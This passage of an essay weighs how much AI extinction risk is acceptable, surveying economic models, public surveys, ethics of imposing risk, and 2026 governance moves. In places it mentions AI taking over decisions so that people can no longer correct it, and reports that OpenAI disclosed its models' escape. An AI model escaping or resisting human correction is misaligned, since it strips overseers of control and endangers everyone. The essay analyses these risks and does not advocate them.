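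Longer pauses can be worthwhile when the risk keeps falling. If it falls by about 10% a year, waiting 13 years cuts a 1% yearly risk to 0.27%. But the planner then runs the safer AI for longer, which offsets some of the reduction in total risk. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the original results had missed some worthwhile pauses because of a coding error, so the case for pausing is stronger than they suggested.

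### A cutoff of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner arrive at a much lower cutoff than Jones. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They think explosive growth would require this AI to take over the main decisions, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. People could then no longer correct the AI.

Extinction can then happen in two ways. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may begin with good goals and fail to correct them when circumstances change. For example, it might ignore pollution that turns out to be deadly. If p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong and p₄ that it can't correct good goals later, then

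p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four to 50% gives 19%. The paper examines what risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should accept, and does not present the 19% as a forecast.

Their baseline has a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and 30% yearly growth after a takeover, compared with 1.75% without one. They conclude that people should build the AI in these cases:

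| Type of risk | Condition for building it |
|---|---|
| Possible extinction at takeover | Probability below 0.28% |
| Certain extinction later | At least 196 years after takeover |
| 0.003% risk at takeover, plus possible extinction 50 years later | Probability of the later extinction below 1.2% |
| Continuous risk that rises with the logarithm of consumption | Never |

The first three conditions are versions of the same result. At a 3% discount rate, a loss 196 years from now counts for 0.28% of the same loss today, and a loss 50 years from now counts for 22%. In the last case, the growth that makes people richer also makes extinction more likely. (One passage of the paper gives the first cutoff as 0.0028%, but the authors' tables and conclusions give 0.28%.)

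Jones's formula gives about 10% at the same curvature, even with much slower growth from AI. The difference comes mainly from how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption C as a multiple of the level at which life is worth no more than death. At their curvature, a year's well-being is

u(C) = 2 × (1 − 1/√C),

which can never exceed 2. Their tables imply that C is about 47,000 today, so well-being is already at 99.5% of its maximum. Even infinite wealth could add only about half a percent, and ordinary growth would deliver some of that anyway.

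On this scale, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. For Jones's average American, that is $17 million per year of life, more than the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a whole life. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, and nothing else changes, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

The baseline also leaves out the possibility that AI lengthens lives. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might prevent other causes of extinction, but argue that those risks are far smaller than the risk from AI. Jones's argument about mortality concerned the ordinary deaths of individuals, so this doesn't answer it. If Growiec and Prettner's 3% discount rate includes a 1% yearly chance of dying and AI halves that chance, the cutoff rises to about 17%. With both changes, it is about 30%.

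So 0.28% is weak evidence that a 5% risk is unacceptable. The figure depends on the assumption that people in rich countries have almost nothing left to gain, which most of them would probably reject.

### Paying 87.5% of consumption

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people should pay to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year.

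That figure uses logarithmic utility instead of the baseline curvature of 1.5. A year's well-being today is then ln 47,000, or about 10.8. Growth of 30% a year, discounted at 3%, adds 0.30/0.03, or 10, to the average over time, making 20.8. A 10% risk of extinction takes away a tenth of this, about 2.08. Giving up a share s of consumption every year lowers well-being by −ln(1 − s). The planner will pay until the two losses are equal:

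1 − s = e<sup>−2.08</sup> ≈ 0.125.

People would keep an eighth of their consumption. At 30% growth, they would regain today's living standard in about seven years and then rise far above it. Most of what they give up is wealth they don't have yet, and with logarithmic utility most of that wealth adds little to their well-being.

The planner would still build the AI at a 10% risk if the alternative was never having it, since the cutoff is 45% with logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates. This is consistent with the result, because people can think a gamble is worth taking and still pay almost anything to make it safer.

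Under the more cautious assumptions of Jones's value of life and only 1.75% growth, the payment would still be about 48% of consumption. But these figures are the maximum that people should pay for a guarantee that the risk is gone, and nobody can offer that guarantee.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build AI and that spending can remove only some of the danger. In his baseline, the risk of extinction ten years from now is 1%. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The model's planner ignores future generations and chooses what share of GDP to spend each year until the danger arrives.

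In Jones's baseline, the best level of safety spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including initial risks between zero and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Counting future people equal in number to those alive today raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

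Jones compares spending on AI safety with the response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount for AI was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His minimum of 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on a life, however. Spending that share for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income. It lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about 0.6 years of consumption, since he values a life at 180 years of consumption. The model appears to count only one of the ten years of lost consumption. If all ten are counted and his other assumptions are unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and the best share would be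 15.8% if the initial risk were 10%.

His conclusion therefore looks too strong for someone who believes the risk is 1%, but about right for someone who agrees with Hubinger. It also depends on how well safety spending works, which nobody knows. In a rough version of the calculation in the paper, Jones assumed a 1% risk, and that 1% more spending would cut that risk by 0.01% of its size. In slides four months later, he assumed the risk was ten times smaller and the spending ten times more effective, and got the same answer, 1.8% of GDP. He ended the slides by asking what evidence there is that such spending works.

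### The models side by side

The table covers the models that weigh a benefit against extinction. It leaves out Gan's model and Jones's spending model because neither gives a highest acceptable risk.

| Model | Benefit of AI | Whose welfare counts | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, wealth only | 10% growth instead of 2% | Present and future people, discounted | 1.9% to 35% |
| Jones, wealth and health | The same, with the death rate halved | Present and future people, discounted | 26.5% to 57% |
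| harsimony | Infinite wealth and faster population growth | Present and future people, with extra people valued in several ways | 8% to 52% |
| Houlden | 10% growth while the AI runs, 2% afterwards | Present and future people, discounted | No cutoff; the planner runs a total risk of 14%, or none if γ = 2 |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth instead of 1.75% | Present and future people, discounted | 0.28%, or 45% with logarithmic utility |
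| Binder | Protection from other causes of extinction | Humanity as a whole | About 1% |
| Bostrom, now or never | 1,400 more years of life instead of 40 | People now alive | 97% |
| Bostrom, with delay | 1,400 more years of life instead of 40 | People now alive | 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year |

Several researchers have quantified the benefits of transformative AI, which the heads of the AI companies have not done when explaining why they accept the risk of extinction.

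Some of these numbers have better evidence behind them than others. Economists have measured past growth, death rates and what people pay to avoid small risks. Their estimates of the curvature of utility are mostly above 1, but these come from ordinary decisions about work and saving. The benefits of AI are assumed, including Jones's 10% growth and Bostrom's 1,400 years. Growiec and Prettner base their 30% on the theory that a fully automated economy would grow about as fast as its stock of computers and robots, but no economy has ever worked that way.

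A 5% risk is acceptable in every row where AI greatly lengthens the lives of people now living. It is too high in Binder's model, because humanity will probably survive the wait for a safer system. If wealth is the only benefit, whether the risk is acceptable depends on how much better life can get for people who are already rich. Economists can't settle that from existing data, because nobody has lived at the levels of consumption these models predict.

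## What people answer when asked to trade catastrophe risk for benefits

Häggström guessed that most people would refuse even a 1% risk for the prospect of living to 1,000. In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland offered 933 Australians a smaller benefit at the same risk, and half refused.

### The Queensland answers

The project's full name is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, or SARA. Its technical report dates from 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The psychologist Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives these results:

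| What the survey asked about | Answer |
|---|---|
| A 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would not accept it |
| Delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% support |
| Delaying it by 50 years | Majority support |
| AI at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% expect it |

A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A bigger limitation is that Noetel's article gives neither the exact questions nor the full range of answers. Half the respondents had a cutoff below 1% for the first bargain, but the others' cutoffs might have been 2% or 20%.

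The word "catastrophic" is also ambiguous. Noetel mentions biological weapons, nuclear strikes and threats nobody has considered yet, and some of these could kill a great many people without ending humanity.

### One percent against 33%

In Bostrom's simplest model, someone with 40 years left to live could justify a risk of death of up to 33% for 20 extra years of life, or a 1% risk for about five extra months. The survey offered almost 50 times those five months, plus a solution to climate change, and half the respondents still refused.

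People may dread extinction far more than their own deaths. But to lower the cutoff from 33% to 1%, they would have to count extinction as an extra loss worth nearly 50 times the 40 years they have left. Some people may feel that strongly about extinction, but most of the British adults asked about wars that kill 80% or 100% of humanity apparently didn't.

If respondents imagined a smaller catastrophe, their refusal is even harder to explain by life expectancy. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity and left the survivors with ordinary lifespans but no benefits, accepting the risk would raise life expectancy as long as the risk was below 83%.

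Concern for descendants is a better explanation, but only if it includes people who haven't been born. A ten-year-old with 70 years left would also gain 20 years, so that child's cutoff is 22%, still far above 1%. Counting future generations could lower the cutoff much further, because they might lose nothing from a delay.

Other respondents may not have believed in the prize. To refuse a 1% risk for that reason alone, they would have to give AI only about a 2% chance of delivering the extra 20 years. Even people who distrust AI companies might find that too pessimistic. (Only 23% of the respondents trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety.)

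Some people may not want much longer lives. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about possible reasons to develop AI. For AI as capable as human experts, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason and 8% thought it was a bad one. For superhuman AI, 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason and 22% thought it was a bad one. But twenty extra years is much less radical than an end to death, so not wanting a longer life probably explains only part of the refusal.

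People also bring their own risk estimates to a hypothetical question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. A respondent who thinks the risk is 15% may refuse a bargain described as carrying a 1% risk. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because 15% is also below 33%.

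The gap between the most common answer and the median may mean that many people don't use small percentages precisely. They might say 1% when they mean "almost certainly not", yet treat a 1% risk in a trade as a disaster that could really happen. Researchers could test this by offering some people a 0.1% risk and others a 5% risk. If both groups refused about equally often, the Queensland result would show that people are reluctant to gamble with catastrophe, but not that their cutoff is near 1%.

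Answers also depend on whether respondents thought they were choosing for themselves or for everyone. Many people would have an operation with a 1% risk of death but would hesitate to order it for their neighbours. Starr's factor of a thousand implies that people who would accept a 33% risk by choice would accept a risk of only about 1 in 3,000 if somebody else imposed it. The factor is only a rough guide, but the difference is large enough to explain the refusals.

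Several explanations can combine to produce a low cutoff. Suppose someone thinks the extra 20 years have a one-in-four chance of arriving and counts extinction as a further loss worth ten times the status quo. Neither opinion is extreme, and together they lower the cutoff to about 1.1%. Half the respondents may therefore have been considering things that a life-expectancy calculation leaves out, so their answers don't show that they were bad at arithmetic.

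### Waiting ten years, or fifty

The support for a ten-year delay is easier to reconcile with the models. About 7.5% of people alive today would die during those ten years. If AI stopped ageing as soon as it launched, launching immediately at a 5% risk would give the average person a 95% chance of benefiting. Waiting ten years for the risk to fall to 0.5% would give them about a 92% chance, so Bostrom's assumptions slightly favour launching now.

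If success would add only 20 years of life, delaying the launch gives a higher life expectancy. The average person would have 57 years to live with an immediate launch and about 58 with a launch in ten years. People who survive the wait lose almost nothing by getting the treatment later, as long as it still adds 20 years.

A 50-year delay is much harder to justify by self-interest, because most of the adults who answered would be dead or very old when it ended. Someone who expected AI to add 20 years to their life would give up about 17 years on average by turning down the gamble. Majority support for the delay therefore suggests that many respondents cared about later generations or didn't expect to benefit much from AI.

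For humanity as a whole, both delays look sensible if the risk falls as promised. Under the forecasts that put other threats of extinction or near-extinction below 0.03% a year, waiting 50 years would add less than 1.5 percentage points of risk. It would remove 4.5 points of AI risk, assuming the 50-year question offered the same reduction as the 10-year one.

The ten-year question assumes that a delay would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, but how much a delay would reduce the risk is one of the main points of disagreement. A cut that large in a decade means reducing the risk by about a fifth every year, twice as fast as in Bostrom's usual example. Respondents could reasonably support a delay on those terms and oppose a real pause that they thought would achieve less. The answers also don't show whether people would accept slower economic growth or let another country take the lead.

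### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel compares the danger from AI to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. At about 330 people per plane, that would kill roughly 600,000 people a year. This is 4,000 times the roughly 150 annual deaths he gives for commercial aviation. He says AI experts' estimates imply a ratio of 30,000.

He also gives the risk of flying as 1 in 30 million per flight and the lowest expert forecast for an AI catastrophe as 2% by 2100. One figure covers a few hours and the other about 75 years, so the ratio depends on how they are put on the same scale. The table assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone and that the risk is spread evenly until 2100:

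| Comparison | Flying | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight against the whole period to 2100 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 | 600,000 |
| Expected deaths worldwide per year | 150 | 2.2 million | 15,000 |
| Yearly risk for someone who takes two flights a year | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 3,750 | 4,000 |
| Risk per hour, with flights of two and a half hours | 1 in 75 million | 1 in 33 million | About 2 |

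Noetel's ratio of 4,000 matches the yearly risk for a person who takes two flights a year. But his comparison with Dreamliners uses deaths worldwide, and on that measure a 2% risk of extinction would be about 15,000 times worse than flying. A ratio of 4,000 would fit a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills about a quarter of humanity.

The hourly comparison makes AI look almost as safe as flying, but a passenger is in danger for only a few hours, so the yearly comparison is more useful for deciding what risk to allow. Noetel overstates the case when he calls this the risk Australians "currently face", because the forecasts run to 2100 and much of the danger would come from systems nobody has built yet.

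The same ambiguity affects the answer of the 94% who expect AI to be at least as safe as aviation. Matching aviation's expected deaths would limit extinction risk to about 1 in 55 million a year, fairly close to Stuart Russell's suggestion of 1 in 100 million, while matching its risk per hour would allow about 1 in 8,600 a year. Respondents presumably meant that AI should be very safe.

Expecting AI to be as safe as aviation is also different from refusing any AI that is less safe. If all 933 people answered both questions, at least 44% of them expected AI to match aviation's safety but didn't refuse the 1% risk when the survey offered something in return. They may think that companies should make AI as safe as a plane, but that an unsafe AI could still be worth having if the benefits were large enough.

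### Trades without a number

The Queensland survey appears to be the only one that asks people to weigh a specific benefit against a specific risk of catastrophe. Several others ask people to choose between safety and some advantage but don't state the size of the risk.

In September 2026, a few days after Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%, the polling firm Public First asked Americans for Politico about two trade-offs between AI's risks and benefits. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reports that 48% favoured pausing development of more advanced AI, while 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. On the second trade-off, 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. The second result is probably a better guide to support for a pause by one country alone, because someone who wants a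 pause if everyone stops may oppose one if a rival continues.

In a 2026 University of Wisconsin-Madison survey, 49.5% of American respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits. Those respondents would at least consider a trade, though the question didn't mention extinction.

In Bryson Gillette's survey, where people rated benefits and risks separately, 66% of respondents said the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 58% said ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it. The difference between these figures doesn't show how much risk people would accept, because a person can think both reasons are good and the survey didn't say how likely either outcome was. When respondents chose an overall position, 64% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that developers should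 first confirm they can control it. Only 30% chose never, so at least a third of the sample would allow it if developers could prove it was safe, which is a much stricter condition than accepting a 5% risk.

Twenty-three percent of respondents called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, and others may have misread the double negative.

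Polls about general worry are even less useful. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but people can worry about a risk and still think it is worth taking.

Australians may also be unusually cautious about AI. In a Pew survey of more than 30 countries, they were among the most likely to be more concerned than excited about its growing use (Xinhua, *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits*, 2026). People elsewhere might accept more than a 1% risk, especially where incomes are low and an extra 20 years of life or faster growth would make a larger difference.

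AI researchers have answered many questions about the size of the risk, but apparently none about how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey that asked experts and American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, then choose whether to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate AI development. Those choices don't show how much risk a respondent would accept, because someone could choose to slow down either because they thought the risk was high or because they would accept very little.

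*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a larger survey from 2023 in which AI researchers gave a median chance of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

Kestin and Soares also found that risk estimates can change quickly. They surveyed 89 people before and after a roughly hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, if an hour of discussion can change people's estimates this much, their cutoffs may be just as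 easy to change, particularly if they have never had to choose one.

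## Who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf

Half of the people in the Queensland survey refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, but no AI company has to act on their answer. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing people to a risk they have not agreed to run, and Häggström and Russell accuse AI companies of it. The accusation makes sense only if something could count as permission. The candidates include the consent of everyone exposed, the consent they would give if asked, a benefit to each of them, a vote, and a treaty between governments.

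### A veto for each person

Consent is the most obvious source of authority, since it separates surgery from assault. But a risk to everyone would need the consent of all 8.3 billion people, and babies can't consent. Even if everyone could, and each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 4,000.

A rule requiring everyone's agreement would forbid most existing technology, because cars, aircraft and power stations all endanger bystanders and somebody always objects. The rule also protects people only from risks that other people create. Someone with cancer never agreed to have it, yet a single stranger could block the technology that might cure it. It is unreasonable to expect developers to get everyone's agreement, but that doesn't excuse them from seeking any agreement at all.

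Relying on hypothetical consent avoids giving every person a veto. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim because the patient would presumably agree. But doctors rely on that presumption only when they can't ask the patient, and most people can be asked whether they accept the risk from AI. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. It can show that people have good reasons to agree, but then those reasons justify the risk and the imagined consent adds nothing.

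The result also depends on how we imagine people choosing. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone with an equal chance of being anybody, who would pick whatever gave the highest average well-being. That leads back to calculations like those of Jones and Bostrom. John Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would protect whoever ended up worst off. The worst position is about equally bad with or without the gamble, because a child who will die this week without AI loses almost nothing if everyone dies this week. Rawls's rule therefore gives little guidance here, although it seems to rule out the gamble. He also meant it for the basic institutions of a society.

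### Rights against risk

Another approach starts from individual rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights. He found no natural threshold, and forbidding every risk would leave people free to do almost nothing. He considered allowing risky acts as long as the person responsible compensates anyone who gets hurt. That can't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

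Nozick also thought that people sometimes owe compensation to those they stop from doing something risky. If the law forbids a person with epilepsy to drive, the people it makes safer should compensate that person for the disadvantage. He didn't extend this to playing Russian roulette on unwilling people. If imposing a 5% risk of extinction is like roulette in this respect, the public could stop the developers without owing them compensation. A developer would reply that roulette offers its victims no benefit, whereas AI might double their lifespans. But Nozick didn't think that expecting to benefit someone was enough to justify overriding their rights, so he would probably still require consent.

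David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), argued that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them. On this view, a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he passed. A developer who ran a 5% risk of human extinction would likewise need a justification, even if the launch went perfectly. Strong enough reasons can override such a right, so McCarthy's view puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

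In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more definite test. He concludes that the usual method of weighting outcomes by their probabilities doesn't solve the problem. He starts instead from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He thinks the right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. In traffic, for example, other drivers endanger me, but I can drive too, and an ambulance can reach me.

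A 5% risk from AI might satisfy the condition about advantage if everyone got the medical benefits. The equity condition would be harder to meet, because a few companies would be endangering 8.3 billion people, most of whom have no say in how the companies run the risk or share the gains. Governments could partly fix this before a launch, for instance with enforceable rules that new treatments must reach everyone. Hansson's test therefore seems to rule out running a 5% risk on current terms, though not forever.

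It also leaves open what the advantage is compared with. Most people might be better off with risky AI than with none, and better off still with safer AI ten years later. Steigleder remarks in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have so far produced only philosophical sketches. The lack of a clear baseline for comparison is one reason.

### Whether each person gains

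Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Each person's complaint counts separately, so small benefits to millions can't together outweigh one person's terrible loss. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) applied the theory to risk by looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second has a 99.9% chance of leaving each child completely healthy and a 0.1% chance of doing nothing, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick allows the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects.

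By the same reasoning, a 5% risk of extinction could be permissible if everyone's prospects improve. If success added only 20 years to each life and the alternative was never building AI, even a newborn would gain years on average. Like Jones's planner, someone who applies this test treats a 5% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a random 5% of people. But Frick himself argued in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity's survival has a value of its own, which would count against the gamble even if it improved everyone's prospects.

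Contractualists could judge policies by their actual results instead of people's prospects, but *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope (2012)* explains that this makes it hard to justify roads or vaccines, because almost every public policy kills somebody. But if only prospects count, contractualism starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. People would then have a complaint about a dangerous launch even if it succeeded, as they do on McCarthy's view.

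When to launch AI divides people more than whether to build it at all. The Queensland survey offered a choice between a launch now at a 5% risk and a launch in ten years at a 0.5% risk. This example assumes that a successful launch would stop ageing for everyone still alive. The table gives each person's approximate chance of living to see a success.

| Person | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
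|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old in a rich country | 95% | 99% |
| 50-year-old in a rich country | 95% | 95% |
| 80-year-old in a rich country | 95% | 50% |
| Average of everyone alive | 95% | 92% |

Waiting is better than launching now for anyone whose chance of dying in the next ten years is below about 4.5%. In rich countries that means people under about 50, and in poorer countries the age is lower. Most people alive are young enough to gain from waiting, so a majority voting selfishly would choose to wait, even though launching now gives a higher average chance of survival.

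Contractualism gives a different result from the vote. The 80-year-old would lose 45 percentage points by waiting, while the ten-year-old would lose only about four by going ahead. If the strongest individual complaint decides, the 80-year-old's prevails, however many children are on the other side. One could resist this result by treating an imposed death as worse than a death from old age that AI might have prevented. The rights theories support that distinction, but it is harder to derive from a comparison of prospects.

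### Priority for the worst off

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours developing transformative AI sooner. His argument assumes that the worst off have less to lose and less time to wait. Although poor countries have younger populations, he says that people there still have fewer years left on average because they die younger.

The argument depends partly on who counts as badly off. If it's the people with the fewest years left, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner. If it's the people with the shortest total lives, the effect in rich countries is similar, because people around 80 can expect shorter total lives than younger people, who will benefit from decades of medical progress, and than people much older than 80, who have already lived unusually long.

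Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much beyond 70 adds little. It favours the young and would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects it because old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

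He may be right to reject the full cup, but his argument has another weakness. He decides who is worst off by looking at how people would fare without AI. If AI killed everyone, a ten-year-old would have had only ten years of life, far less than an 80-year-old gets without AI. Someone who gives priority to the people who *end up* worst off should count that child's loss heavily, which favours caution.

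Poor people gain from faster AI development only if they get a share of the benefits. People in countries without AI companies can't count on even the two extra years of life that would roughly make up for a 5% risk of extinction. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, yet everyone would face the same risk.

People not yet born cannot consent, vote or sue, and if the gamble fails they will never exist. Imagining what they would say doesn't help much either. Anyone born after a launch would live in a world where it succeeded and would probably be glad it happened, so their approval would be weak evidence that the risk was acceptable.

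### A lawsuit to save the Earth

In March 2008 two Hawaii residents, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, asked a federal court there to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which they feared could destroy the Earth. They sued CERN, which was building the collider near Geneva, and the American agencies that had helped pay for it. CERN's safety review had dismissed the danger. A commentator at Conflict of Laws joked that any court should have jurisdiction to prevent the end of the world, since the consequences would reach almost everywhere.

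In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit over CERN's collider without deciding whether the collider was safe. The plaintiffs relied on an American law that requires a study of environmental effects before any "major Federal action". Chief Judge Helen Gillmor found that the United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost and had no vote on CERN's council. She concluded that its role was too small to count as a major federal action, so the court didn't have jurisdiction. Quoting the Supreme Court, she wrote that the political process was "the appropriate forum in which to air policy disagreements".

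Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the ruling. Three judges held that he had no standing, the legal right to bring a case, because "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. They added that a ruling in his favour would have changed nothing, since CERN controlled the collider and Wagner had never properly served it with the lawsuit. So he could object only in a court with no power over CERN, and Americans had no vote in the body that governed it.

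Someone who sued an AI company would be in a better position than Wagner in some ways. American courts have jurisdiction over American companies, and unlike CERN, the developers don't deny the danger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the environmental law that Wagner used applies to federal actions, which don't include a company training a model with its own money. A judge might also consider a 10% estimate speculative when the system doesn't exist yet. Courts are much better at compensating people after an injury than at preventing one, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

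### Votes and treaties

Judge Gillmor's answer was that politics should settle the question. A democratic decision has clear advantages because it gives people a say without giving each of them a veto, and because voters can consider things that a life-expectancy model leaves out. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree.

No election covers the whole world. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, and Americans and Chinese together about 21%. Even a unanimous vote in both countries would leave almost four-fifths of the people at risk without a say. Children, who have the most to gain from waiting, can't vote anywhere.

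Majority rule is also easier to accept when the losing side can win the next election and change the policy. The losing side keeps that chance after a vote to wait, but nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo, and it would be strange to let a simple majority accept a 5% risk of extinction.

A treaty could represent more of the people at risk, because governments would act for their citizens. It would also help limit the race between companies, which a national vote can't stop in other countries. But most governments have little to bargain with. The Netherlands and Taiwan are exceptions because they supply the chipmaking machines and chips that advanced AI needs.

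Bostrom warns that some countries might cheat on a treaty, and that accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. Enforcement might also require so much control that it pushes the world towards totalitarianism. The comparison has to include these dangers too, but they don't give the companies authority to accept the risk for everyone.

### Who has the decision on AI now

In practice, AI companies decide whether to accept the risk, and most proposals since 2023 have tried to change that. An open letter that year, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

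Of the recent proposals, only this statement makes public approval a condition. Its weakness is that it doesn't define which public has to agree, or how strongly. If 60% of Americans and 30% of Indians approved, the two sides could disagree about whether the condition was met. The ban would also continue by default if nobody organised a vote, which suits people who think the status quo is safe but not people who are dying.

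In July 2026, AI company employees made a more modest request. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories, who included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. After OpenAI disclosed its models' escape that month, Altman also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

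The employees wanted the option to slow down but did not say who should decide whether to use it. Elected politicians have sometimes handed that decision back to the industry. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together to pace development. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

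President Trump's administration has mostly left the decision to the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Accepting responsibility for a risk does not give the companies the authority to impose it, and their voluntary promises give the people at risk no way to refuse.

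Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would let the government block training runs it considers too risky. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is voluntarily adopting a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

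Amodei thinks that developers' choices determine the risk of disaster from AI and can make it very small, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, the case for outside control gets stronger, because the public's safety depends on decisions made inside a few companies. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic. A government with the power to block training could overrule the company, but would need some idea of how much risk is too much.

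Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but points out that liability alone is not enough. Extinction is the clearest case, for the same reason that it is a problem for Nozick's compensation scheme. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and that the company speeds up the race by taking part in it.

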